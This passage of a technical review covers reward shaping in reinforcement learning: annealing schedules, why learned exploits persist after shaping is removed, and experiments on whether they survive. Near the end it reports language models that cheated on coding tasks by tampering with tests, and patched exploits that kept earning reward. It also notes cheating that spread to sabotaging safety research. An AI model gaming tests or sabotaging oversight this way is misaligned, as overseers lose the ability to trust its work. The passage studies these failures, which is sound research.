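(1 + μ)R + F,

which ranks policies in the same way as the additive form R + λF with λ = 1/(1 + μ). The threshold of λ = 0.09 corresponds to μ ≈ 10. EIPO updates μ by

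μ ← μ − β × [J_R(main policy) − J_R(true-reward policy)],

where β is a step size. If the main policy does worse on the true task, μ rises and the bonus loses influence. If it does better, μ falls and the bonus gains influence.

The two policies take turns gathering experience, and EIPO uses each one's experience to improve the other. EIPO switches which policy acts when the current stage stops making progress, and it updates μ after each stage that improves the main policy. The true-reward policy can therefore learn from successes that the bonus helped the main policy find.

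Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. They measured how often a random run of one method beat a random run of another on the same game. EIPO beat training on the true reward alone with probability 0.65, while the usual bonus at a constant weight did so with probability 0.49. EIPO also beat a linearly annealed bonus with probability 0.59. Annealing did better than the constant weight, so a simple schedule gave some of the benefit.

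In most games μ rose during training, as it would with ordinary annealing. But in some games, such as *Carnival*, it fell, and the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus became more important. A schedule that only lowers the weight could not have done this. EIPO's advantage over linear annealing was less clear in games where exploration bonuses are most useful. Its average score there was 436, compared with 384, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

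Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argued that a policy trained only on the true reward is too weak a standard for difficult robot tasks. Their method, HEPO, instead compares the main policy with one trained only on the shaped reward, which they call the heuristic policy. It maximizes

J_R(π) + J_F(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(heuristic policy).

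The update for μ has the same form as in EIPO. In each round, the two policies each gather half the experience and learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more experience than ordinary PPO.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with shaped rewards that experts had carefully designed. HEPO had a 62% probability of beating training on the shaped reward alone. Adding the true and shaped rewards with a constant weight did slightly worse than using the shaped reward alone, and potential-based shaping did no better than using the true reward alone.

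The advantage was larger with rewards from non-experts. Twelve graduate students wrote shaped rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO did significantly better than training on the shaped reward alone with nine of the twelve rewards. Over the middle half of the runs, HEPO averaged 0.94 and the shaped reward alone averaged 0.44, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the experts' reward scores 1.

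Unlike annealing, HEPO never removes the shaped reward. When the main policy does better than the heuristic policy, μ falls toward zero and the shaping weight 1/(1 + μ) rises toward 1. If the heuristic policy succeeds 20% of the time, a policy that succeeds 30% of the time satisfies the constraint, even if another policy could always succeed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy. They did not compare it with linear annealing, so their results don't show whether it works better than a well-chosen schedule.

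In the loop example, neither constraint helps an agent that never finds the goal. In EIPO, both policies would have a true return of zero, so μ would not change. In HEPO, the heuristic policy would also loop and have a true return of zero, which a looping main policy would match.

### Lengthening the planning horizon

A schedule can also change how far ahead the agent plans. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return available from each state. Early in training, the agent plans only a short distance ahead and relies on h for everything beyond that. Over time, it relies less on h and plans further ahead using its own experience.

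Let w stand for the agent's reliance on the heuristic. (Cheng and colleagues write λ for 1 − w, so their λ rises during training.) The agent learns with the modified reward and discount factor

r̃ = r + wγh(s′) and γ̃ = (1 − w)γ.

At w = 1, the agent's objective includes only its immediate reward and the heuristic value of the next state. At w = 0, the agent trains on the original task. With γ = 0.99, the planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ̃), is about 2 steps at w = 0.5, 17 steps at w = 0.05 and 100 steps at w = 0.

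Potential-based shaping can use the same h but does not change the discount factor, so the agent still has to learn about rewards far in the future, even if h already describes them well.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the gap between a policy's true return and the best possible one is exactly the sum of two terms, regret and bias. Regret measures how far the policy falls short in the modified task. It tends to be smaller with a short horizon, because the agent needs less experience to learn a short task well. Bias comes from solving the modified task instead of the original one, and equals

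[V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀)] + wγ/(1 − γ) × E[h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)],

where V* and Ṽ* are the best possible returns in the original and modified tasks, and E is an average over the states the agent moves to. The second part grows when the heuristic overrates those states. At w = 0 the two tasks are the same and the bias is zero.

If h is within ε of V* everywhere, the bias is at most ε(1 − γ̃)²/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.35 at w = 0.05 and about 25 at w = 0.5. Adding the same constant to every value of h changes nothing, because only differences between states matter.

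A badly wrong heuristic has to fade almost completely before it stops changing which policy is best. Suppose in the loop example h is 10 at the start and 0 everywhere else. Looping earns 9.9w per step in the modified task and remains the best policy until w falls to about 0.001. If w falls linearly from 1 to 0, it reaches that point after 99.9% of the schedule.

Cheng and colleagues reduced w quickly at first, then more slowly until it levelled off. They tested this on a sparse-reward task in which a simulated arm had to reach a target, using a heuristic based mainly on the arm's distance from it. The agent with this heuristic learned much faster than agents with potential-based shaping or no heuristic, both of which struggled. They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds, but tuned the schedule's starting value and speed separately for each task and heuristic.

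For a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule kept w nearly constant at around 0.05. Setting w below 0.02 reduced performance. Removing the shaping completely would have eliminated the bias, but with limited training the agent did better with a small bias and an easier learning problem. The method is less suitable when the heuristic predicts future return poorly. In Lee and colleagues' cabinet experiment, it scored 0.00 with the non-expert rewards, the same as a random policy.

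### Bonuses that shrink with each visit

The schedules so far mostly use one weight for the whole task, even though an agent may know some parts of it well and others not at all. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, instead gave each action in each state its own bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries that action. The bonus is roughly proportional to

Ṽ/√N,

where Ṽ is the designer's estimate of the value of the states that the action leads to, and N is the number of times the agent has tried it. (Here Ṽ is a guess supplied in advance, like h above.) A bonus that starts at 1 falls to 0.5 after four tries and below 0.09 after 124.

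In the loop example, each trip around the loop would reduce the bonus for looping but leave the bonuses on the path to the goal unchanged. The agent would eventually try the path, even if the designer had set the loop's bonus too high. With a single weight λ, the guidance toward the goal would fade at the same rate as the bonus for looping.

The method also uses Ṽ, the designer's estimate of a state's value, to rule out parts of the task. It assumes that the true best value of a state is never more than β times Ṽ, and caps the agent's own estimates at that level. If the cap shows that an action is worse than the best alternative, the agent soon stops trying it and no longer visits states reachable only through it. If the designer's estimates are too low, the agent can abandon the right action.

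Gupta and colleagues proved that the total return lost over T episodes grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The main term depends on the number of states that the estimates cannot rule out, not on the total number of states.

Experiments in small mazes confirmed the benefit. It was largest when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor and the estimates let it ignore the half without the goal, and much smaller when the agent started at one end and had only one way to go. Capping the value estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonuses. The designer's estimates were the correct values multiplied by random factors, so the experiments did not test guidance that was consistently misleading.

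Both the proof and the experiments rely on exact visit counts. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it would need an approximate measure of how familiar a state is, such as the learned novelty bonus in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

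## Why a learned behavior can outlast the reward that taught it

After shaping ends, only further training can change an agent's behavior, and several things can slow or stop that training.

### Four kinds of persistence

In the simplest case, the true task also requires the behavior that the shaped reward taught, as the simulated sumo matches required good balance.

A behavior can also persist because it doesn't reduce the true reward. For example, a shaped reward might teach a robot arm to approach a cup from above. The true reward is for lifting the cup, and approaching from the side would earn just as much. After annealing, the arm gains nothing by changing its approach, so it may keep reaching from above indefinitely.

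An exploit that blocks success is more serious. Suppose the arm earned shaped reward for keeping its gripper near the cup and learned to hover there without grasping it. Hovering earns nothing once the shaping ends, but the arm can't receive the reward for lifting the cup because it never grasps it.

Finally, earlier training can slow later learning through its effects on the critic, the stored experience or the neural network, however the agent now behaves. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) documented a severe case with simulated robot arms. Arms trained from scratch on a task called push-wall succeeded almost every time after 3 million steps, but arms that had first learned another task, sweep-into, completely failed to learn push-wall in the same number of steps. The reward changed along with the rest of the task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a new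 reward.

The usual way to detect such a trace is to compare the agent with a fresh one. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes a deficit to earlier training if an agent does worse on a second task than an agent trained only on that task. This comparison often fails with annealing because a fresh agent that receives only the sparse reward may learn nothing, so the annealed agent can do far better and still carry a harmful trace.

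### How long it takes to unlearn a choice

Even an agent that already knows a better option can be slow to switch to it. Consider a policy that chooses between two actions once per episode. It has a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, and chooses the better action with probability

x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

If the better action earns Δ more than the other, the expected reward increases with θ at a rate of Δx(1 − x). A policy-gradient method with exact gradients changes θ in proportion to this rate. Because x also changes by x(1 − x) per unit of θ,

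dx/dt = Δx²(1 − x)².

Integrating from x = p to x = 1/2 gives the time until the policy chooses the better action half the time:

T = (1/Δ) × [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)].

When p is small, the first term dominates and T is roughly 1/(pΔ). With a gap of 1, the policy needs about 13 units of time from p = 0.1, 108 from p = 0.01 and 1,013 from p = 0.001. One unit is about one update at a learning rate of 1, or ten updates at 0.1. (With a separate logit for each action, the times are half as long.)

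If the shaped reward favors the worse action by g, the same formula with g in place of Δ gives the time it takes for the probability of the better action to fall from 1/2 to p. Under the true reward, the probability therefore takes g/Δ times as long to return to 1/2.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example already knows the way to the goal and chooses between the loop and the goal once per episode. At λ = 1 the loop is ahead by about 9.1, and at λ = 0 the goal is ahead by 0.904, so each unit of training at full shaping takes about ten units at λ = 0 to undo. If λ instead falls linearly from 1 to 0, the loop is ahead by about 4.1 on average. An agent that started with an even choice would then need to train at λ = 0 for another 4.5 times the length of the schedule to get back to one. Normalizing the advantages would change these times, but the calculation shows why a policy can seem stuck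 long after the best choice has changed.

With more than two actions, the policy can also move toward a mediocre one first. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested a policy that used softmax, the standard function for turning logits into probabilities, to choose among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, the policy initially chose the worst action 94% of the time. When the best action started at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, it needed more than 7,000 updates.

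The difference arises because each logit changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. At the slower starting point, per unit of learning rate, the best action's logit grows by 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, and the middle action's by 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038. The policy therefore shifts toward the middle action first and must then shift to the best action, which is only slightly better.

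Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved a general theorem with the same 1/(pΔ) delay in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. For any learning rate up to 1, some starting policies need at least C/(pΔ) updates to recover a tenth of the lost reward, where C is a positive constant and p is the best action's initial probability. The researchers also found that larger learning rates and normalized gradients did not work well as remedies. The reward stayed fixed in these two papers, but the delay depends only on how one-sided the policy is, not on whether an earlier reward or a bad starting point made it so.

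A more recent method, from *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026), changes the update itself. Mei and Osband point out that bad actions lower the average reward, so a mediocre favorite looks better than average and becomes even more likely. Their update gives little weight to rare actions with negative advantages. From the slow starting point in the three-action example, it escaped much faster than the ordinary policy gradient. For an idealized version, they proved an upper bound on the escape time that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the favorite's probability and the best action's.

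However, their limit also divides by the combined probability of all actions except the favored one. With two actions, that probability is p itself, so the 1/p delay remains. The theory can also fail when states share parameters, as in a neural network, although the method still recovered faster than the ordinary one in a test with a small network.

### When the agent never reaches success

The calculation for two actions is optimistic because it uses exact gradients, which account for actions the agent hasn't tried. A real agent learns from samples. If it chooses the better action with probability 0.001, about 90% of 100-episode batches contain no example of that action.

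In a task with several steps, the gradient for an action depends on how often the agent visits the state, how often it takes the action there, and the action's advantage, so the gradient is zero in states the agent never visits. The convergence proof by Mei and colleagues therefore assumes that training episodes can start in any state. They also gave an example in which the learner settles on a suboptimal policy when episodes never start in some states. Designers of simulated tasks can come closer to meeting the assumption by starting some episodes near the goal.

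Once the shaping reward is gone, an agent that never succeeds gets a return of zero whatever it does, so the reward no longer pushes it toward the goal or away from its old exploit. Any further change in its behavior comes from chance, errors in the critic, or other terms in the training objective.

One common term of this kind is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting less predictably. With two actions and a gap of 1, a bonus of weight 0.1 cuts the recovery time from p = 0.001 from 1,013 units to about 640. The bonus pushes the policy toward choosing both actions equally often, but the update multiplies this push by x(1 − x), so an action with a tiny probability still recovers slowly.

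A stronger bonus can prevent the policy from becoming so one-sided. When the loop is ahead by 9.1, a bonus with a weight of 2 keeps the probability of choosing the goal from falling below about 1%. But if the designer leaves that bonus in place after removing the shaping, the agent chooses the goal only 61% of the time, so the designer has to reduce the bonus too. Mei and colleagues proved that a learner choosing among actions in a single state can train with the bonus at first and then drop it, but they had only partial results for reducing it gradually.

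An entropy bonus cannot direct the agent toward success. An agent that returned to fully random behavior would again face the problem the designer added shaping to solve. Mei and colleagues note that the randomness does not depend on what the agent has yet to learn, so it is not a satisfactory solution to exploration.

### Outdated estimates and stored rewards

The critic can keep assigning a high value to an exploit even when the agent can already complete the task. Many critics learn partly from their own estimates. They move an action's value toward the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the next state, so an outdated value for the next state makes the update outdated too.

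Suppose a Q-learning table in the loop example gives looping a value of 10, which is correct at λ = 1, and going to the goal a value of 0.904. The designer then sets λ to zero. A trip around the loop now earns nothing, but it returns the agent to the start, whose estimated value is still 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value of looping is

10 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 10 − 10) = 9.99.

The estimate falls by only 0.1% per trip, so looping keeps looking better than the goal for about 2,400 trips. If each trip instead moved the estimate a tenth of the way toward the total reward from looping forever, which is now zero, looping would stop looking better after 23 trips.

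Gradual annealing reduces this problem. In the example, the outdated part of the estimate shrinks to 37% of its size in about 1,000 trips, so the table can keep up with a schedule much longer than that. An abrupt switch leaves the whole error for the agent to unlearn afterward. For shaping that the agent computes from its own value estimates, Bahrpeyma suggests updating the shaping less often than the critic, but calls this a design idea, not an established solution.

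Learners that reuse old experience have a second source of outdated rewards, because their replay buffer may contain steps from when λ was much higher. Suppose the buffer holds the latest million steps, λ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, and the agent loops throughout. When λ reaches zero, the average stored reward for looping still corresponds to λ = 0.5. If the agent draws steps from the buffer at random, the stored rewards still favor the loop for about another 575,000 steps.

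*PEBBLE* (2021) trained simulated robots with a reward that was learned from a trainer's feedback and updated during training. Old rewards in the replay buffer could make learning unstable, so *PEBBLE* recalculated the reward for every stored step after each update. This stabilized learning and greatly improved performance.

The same approach should work for annealing with very little computation. If the buffer stores the true reward R and the shaped reward F separately, the learner can calculate R + λF with the current λ each time it uses a step. If the buffer stores only the total, the learner has to recalculate F to separate the two. Methods such as PPO discard their experience after a few updates, so they avoid outdated stored rewards, but their critic can still be out of date.

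When the designer doesn't know how the reward has changed, the learner can discard old experience. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a method that removes much older stored steps from near the agent's current surroundings. The paper tested the method on tasks where only the reward changed and exploration was easy. An agent that never leaves a loop would replace its old experience of the loop but gain no new experience of the goal.

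### Effects on the neural network

In a neural network, a learned behavior may also persist because training keeps adjusting the same weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning as a series of optimization problems, each of which starts where the previous one ended. Annealing fits this description because each reduction in λ creates a slightly different problem. Most experiments on plasticity, a network's ability to learn from new experience, keep the reward fixed or change the whole task, so they support this explanation of persistence after annealing only by analogy.

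In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied the tendency to learn too much from early experience. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps before resuming normal training. After almost a million new steps, the robot still had not recovered. The setup is unrealistically extreme, but it shows that early training alone can ruin later learning.

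A second experiment in the same paper tested whether poor performance came from a failure to learn or a failure to explore. The robot performed poorly when its networks received nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a fresh agent with the same settings, and that agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The experience was good enough, but the original networks could not learn from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) explains that such a test is useful because an agent influences the data it learns from, so either poor learning or poor exploration can cause poor performance.

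Nikishin and colleagues studied an agent that had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart for a sparse reward. Its critic collapsed and it made no progress, although about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal. An annealed agent could get stuck in the same way even if it occasionally succeeds. But the reward stayed the same throughout all these experiments, so none of them measured the effect of removing a shaped reward.

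Earlier training can also leave damage that doesn't show in the situations the agent trained on. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with image classification, where exploration plays no part. They trained networks on labeled images, altering the data during the first 1,000 passes and gradually reducing the alteration to zero. The remaining 1,500 passes used the full, correct data.

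| Early training data | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data, gradually expanded | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks ended up almost perfect on the training images, but those trained on altered data early on did worse on new images. Igl and colleagues proposed that a network tends to reuse the image features it has already learned to respond to, even when better ones are available.

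They tested this idea by training networks first on a fixed mixture of correct and altered data and then on correct data alone. Early features that were useful but not ideal for the final task caused a marked drop in accuracy on new images, while almost useless ones did little lasting harm. The result may be relevant to shaping, because a good shaped reward also teaches something useful but imperfect. This is only an analogy, since the experiment changed images and labels, not a robot's reward.

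Long training can cause a more general loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Averaged over 100 runs, the robot did well until the first change and then got progressively worse, although the reward formula never changed.

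They also trained the robot for 50 million steps with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most units in its network had become inactive. A decline after annealing could therefore come from long training rather than from the shaped reward. To tell which caused it, a designer would need to train comparison agents for just as long without changing the reward.

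*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games. The agents lost their ability to learn good policies, and their networks became less active. Switching games changes the images and the rules as well as the reward.

The failures on push-wall do not fit a simple account in which networks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. After failing at push-wall, the robot arms in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues did much better on a third task. Four methods for preserving plasticity also left the success rate on push-wall far below that of training from scratch. In 780 further experiments with pairs of tasks, the size of the harm depended on the tasks, their order and the learning algorithm. The harm was generally greater with PPO than with soft actor-critic,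 which reuses stored experience. The effect of a shaped reward may likewise depend on how the behavior it teaches relates to the true task, as well as on how long the designer keeps it.

The precise cause of plasticity loss was still unknown as of *AltNet* (2025), although the loss often occurs together with inactive neurons and growing weights. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that how random a PPO policy's actions are significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Exploration and plasticity are therefore hard to study separately.

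In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, when a shaped reward usually has the most weight. In the hardest noisy conditions, the main problem was unstable learning in the critic rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

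### Resets and distillation

The most direct remedy is to reset some or all of the network's weights to new random values. Nikishin and colleagues did this periodically while keeping the replay buffer, so the agent could quickly relearn from its earlier experience. Resets raised the average score over the middle half of the runs by 26% on 26 Atari games. On simulated control tasks, they raised it by 31% for soft actor-critic and 34% for a method that learns from camera images, although the confidence intervals for soft actor-critic overlapped. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

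Unlike in these experiments, an annealed agent's buffer may still contain the old shaped rewards. If it does, a new network trained on that buffer will learn from them again, so the designer should recalculate the stored rewards first. If the buffer contains no successes, a reset removes the exploit but returns the agent to the original problem of finding a sparse reward by chance. PPO usually has no large buffer to relearn from, so a full reset can also destroy useful skills such as walking.

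Distillation keeps those skills by training a fresh network to copy the old network's outputs. In image experiments by Igl and colleagues, fresh networks learned to copy the damaged networks' predictions on the training images. Without seeing the true labels, they became as accurate on new images as ordinarily trained networks. A version for reinforcement learning repeatedly trains a new network to copy the current policy and critic during training. The new network also learns from reward while the weight on copying gradually falls to zero. Adding this to PPO improved performance in mazes and several video games.

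Distillation copies what the agent does, whether or not the true task requires it. It can repair a network whose internal features have become a poor basis for further learning, but if a robot arm hovers near a cup, a perfect copy of its policy will hover there too. If the copied critic is out of date, the new one will be too. To keep the skills but remove an exploit, a designer would have to copy only selected behavior, such as successful episodes, or give the new network a different way to find success.

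Ahn and colleagues combined the two remedies for robots that learn a series of tasks. They reset one network before it learned each new task and trained a second network to copy its behavior and that of earlier experts. On long series of robot-arm tasks, this method had higher success rates than other recent methods. In annealing, the tasks before and after the reward changes are usually much more alike, so a full reset would discard more useful learning.

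Gentler methods are meant to preserve plasticity throughout training. Dohare and colleagues continually reinitialized a small fraction of the network's least-used units and added a slight penalty on large weights. The walking robot then largely kept its ability to adapt to new friction. But combining remedies does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets with layer normalization, which rescales signals inside a network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise they tested.

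## Experiments on whether exploits survive the change of reward

Few experiments directly test whether an agent keeps using an exploit after the reward that led to it is removed. Researchers usually report an agent's score at the end of training, which can rise even if the agent uses the exploit as often as before. The best evidence from robotics comes from experiments with other aims. Researchers have done more work on language models, but under different conditions.

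### What a decisive experiment needs

To test whether the robot arm that learned to hover near a cup stops hovering after annealing, an experimenter has to count how often it hovers and how often it lifts the cup, both before and after setting the shaping weight to zero. Training at zero weight then has to run for a long time. In the earlier calculation for a choice between a loop and a goal, each unit of training at full shaping took about ten units to undo, so after a short run the experimenter could mistake slow recovery for permanent persistence.

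The experiment also needs comparison agents. An arm that keeps its shaped reward shows how much hovering would have continued without the change of reward. A fresh arm trained only on the true reward shows how much hovering happens for reasons unrelated to shaping, such as difficulty with grasping. If that arm learns nothing from the sparse reward, the experimenter can instead use an arm whose shaping never favored hovering, for example one with a potential-based reward.

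*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has many of the controls needed to test whether exploits survive a change of reward. In one of its grid worlds, an agent can earn a false bonus of 5 in a way that moves a box against the true objective. The paper measures true performance separately from the observed reward over ten random seeds, and it includes an agent trained on the true reward and a frozen policy. But the agents train first in a safe version of each grid world and encounter the false bonus only afterward, so the experiment tests how exploits begin rather than whether they end.

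Varying the length of the first phase would show whether longer shaping makes an exploit harder to remove. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses this design for a simulated choice between pressing a lever and leisure. At first, pressing the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and leisure always gives 0.1. After between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing the lever stops giving any reward, and leisure gives 0.6 on average. The paper measures persistence as the probability that the agent presses the lever after 750 trials under the new rewards.

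The experimenter also has to check that the exploit no longer earns reward. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), language models searched for loopholes in simulated rules while an automatic process added patches. Over 100 rounds of training in five environments, later answers often kept the same exploit but reworked it to comply with the wording of the patches. Many of the patches had not fixed the underlying flaw in the reward, so the exploit could still earn reward. A tiny nonzero shaping weight can also keep reinforcing an exploit when the learner normalizes its advantages.

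An exploit that appears after the change may also be new. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, on about 15,000 extra pairs of answers that targeted its known biases. Even so, during training against the new version, its scores kept rising while results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. To tell a surviving exploit from a new one, the experimenter has to track each exploit separately.

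*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested corrected rewards on newly initialized policies in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. The policies performed almost as well as possible, although the glucose policy got worse with much longer training. This is good evidence that the repaired rewards were sound, but it doesn't show whether a policy that had exploited the old reward would recover under the new one.

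### Robot arms first trained on a flawed reward

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full experiment. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In some runs its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Robometer often gave high scores to attempts that opened the upper drawer instead.

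Their results show why a higher success rate is weak evidence that an exploit is gone. They took a policy that had only imitated demonstrations and trained it on Robometer's scores. Its success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also failed by opening the wrong drawer more often, in 25.0% of attempts, up from 14.1%. Both rates could rise because other failures fell from 69% to 48%.

A second set of runs began with a policy that had already learned from flawed rewards. Luo, Xu and colleagues had trained it on demonstrations, then on scores from another visual reward model, and finally on Robometer's scores. In a small test, the last step had raised wrong-drawer failures from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts. They then trained copies of this policy for 5,040 more episodes under different rewards and tested each copy in 512 attempts. The policy started with a success rate of 23.0% and a wrong-drawer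 rate of 16.6%. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Reward in further training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's scores | 5 | +8.4 (5.0 to 12.0) | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.8) |
| Opening the correct drawer, paid at every step | 3 | +13.3 (9.6 to 17.0) | −1.6 (−4.5 to 1.3) |
| Opening the correct drawer, paid at the end | 1 | +19.1 (15.0 to 23.2) | −1.0 (−4.5 to 2.3) |

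Switching to the true task stopped the exploit from becoming more common but did not clearly reduce it. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 22.5% before training on the true task and 17.5% after. With 40 attempts per policy, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The earlier rewards may not have caused all of the remaining failures. The policy that had only imitated demonstrations already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its attempts, though on a different cabinet layout. Without a fresh learner on the same layout for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the 16.6% came from the flawed rewards. The further training may also have been too short.

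A simple calculation suggests why removing a flawed reward might reduce an exploit only slowly. A sparse true reward is zero for an arm that opens the wrong drawer and also zero for an arm that opens no drawer, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer one failure to the other. Consider an idealized learner that maximizes the true reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. According to the standard formula that Luo, Xu and colleagues use, it multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the size of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every kind of failure shrinks by the same factor. An exploit that starts at a rate of w therefore ends at

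w′ = w × (1 − s′)/(1 − s),

where s and s′ are the success rates before and after training.

With the reward at every step, success rose from 23.0% to 36.3%, for which the formula predicts a wrong-drawer rate of 13.7%. This is within the measured interval, but the match is only approximate because the arm also earned partial credit for opening the correct drawer partway. Success would have to reach 61.5% to halve the wrong-drawer rate. For an agent that never succeeds, s and s′ are both zero and the rate does not fall.

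The exploit nearly disappeared in another experiment, where the arm learned to succeed most of the time. The policy turns random noise into movements, so Luo, Xu and colleagues froze it and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. The table compares selectors before and after training on the true task. The predictions come from applying the formula above to the selectors' success counts.

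| Attempts | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures | Predicted failures after training | Failures after training on Robometer's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 → 24 | 9 → 2 | 2.6 | 24 |
| 32 | 11 → 19 | 4 → 3 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 32 | 6 → 18 | 6 → 4 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 64 | 12 → 54 | 8 → 1 | 1.5 | 54 |
| 64 | 10 → 58 | 14 → 0 | 1.6 | 53 |

Over the five runs, training on the true task reduced wrong-drawer failures from 41 to 10 in 224 attempts, close to the predicted 11. Training on Robometer's scores raised them to 187.

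However, the selectors began by choosing all 24 sequences equally often, so they had no habit of their own to unlearn. The frozen network also kept its ability to open the wrong drawer. A better test of persistence would start with the selectors that had learned to open the wrong drawer in most attempts and train them on the true task. They would probably recover more slowly, because they would rarely try the better option.

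In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one, and training on the true reward eliminated the bad behavior. In one arrangement, the arm stacked the wrong cube in 20% of attempts before this training and in none afterward. The policy had been choosing cubes by their position, so changing a single choice could fix the problem. But this habit came from demonstrations, half of which showed the wrong cube, not from an earlier reward.

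### Other evidence from control and robotics

The arms that Luo, Dong and colleagues trained with a misaligned camera are probably the clearest case of a misleading shaped reward that did no lasting harm, but their error in aim was small and easy to correct. Most other experiments lack some part of the design needed to test whether exploits survive. Hu and colleagues gave agents a harmful shaped reward, but the agents either kept it or learned new weights for it. Bansal and colleagues did not try to retrain the wrestlers that had settled into standing still. *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has useful comparison groups, including agents that switch from dense to sparse rewards and agents that receive only one kind. However, it describes its dense reward as potential-based, and such a reward is poorly suited to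 testing exploits because it doesn't make the wrong behavior optimal.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that its bonus stops affecting the reward once it has fully decayed. It adds that this does not undo the agent's earlier updates or give the agent the parameters it would have had without the bonus. In the one seed tested, an agent that kept the bonus ended up close to an agent that lost it. This could mean that the bonus was harmless or that its effects persisted, or it could be a coincidence.

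The number of seeds matters because further training on a sparse reward can be erratic. *DrS* (2024) fine-tuned a robot policy under several rewards. Performance improved quickly at first under all of them, but varied widely between runs under the sparsest. In an experiment on whether exploits survive, some runs could therefore keep an exploit while others lose it.

Ahn and colleagues ran ten seeds for each pair of robot tasks and compared every result with a learner trained from scratch. The complete failure on push-wall described earlier was not typical of all pairs. With soft actor-critic, earlier training on another task rarely harmed learning on tasks in which the arm moved a plate, and training on those plate tasks rarely harmed learning on a later task. These experiments don't show whether exploits survive a change of reward, because the first reward in each pair was for a legitimate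 task.

### Language models that learned to cheat

A language model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can earn the reward by solving the problem or by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests. Researchers can often tell the two apart by checking the solution independently, which makes exploits easier to count than in many robot tasks.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the cheating spread to other misbehavior, including sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

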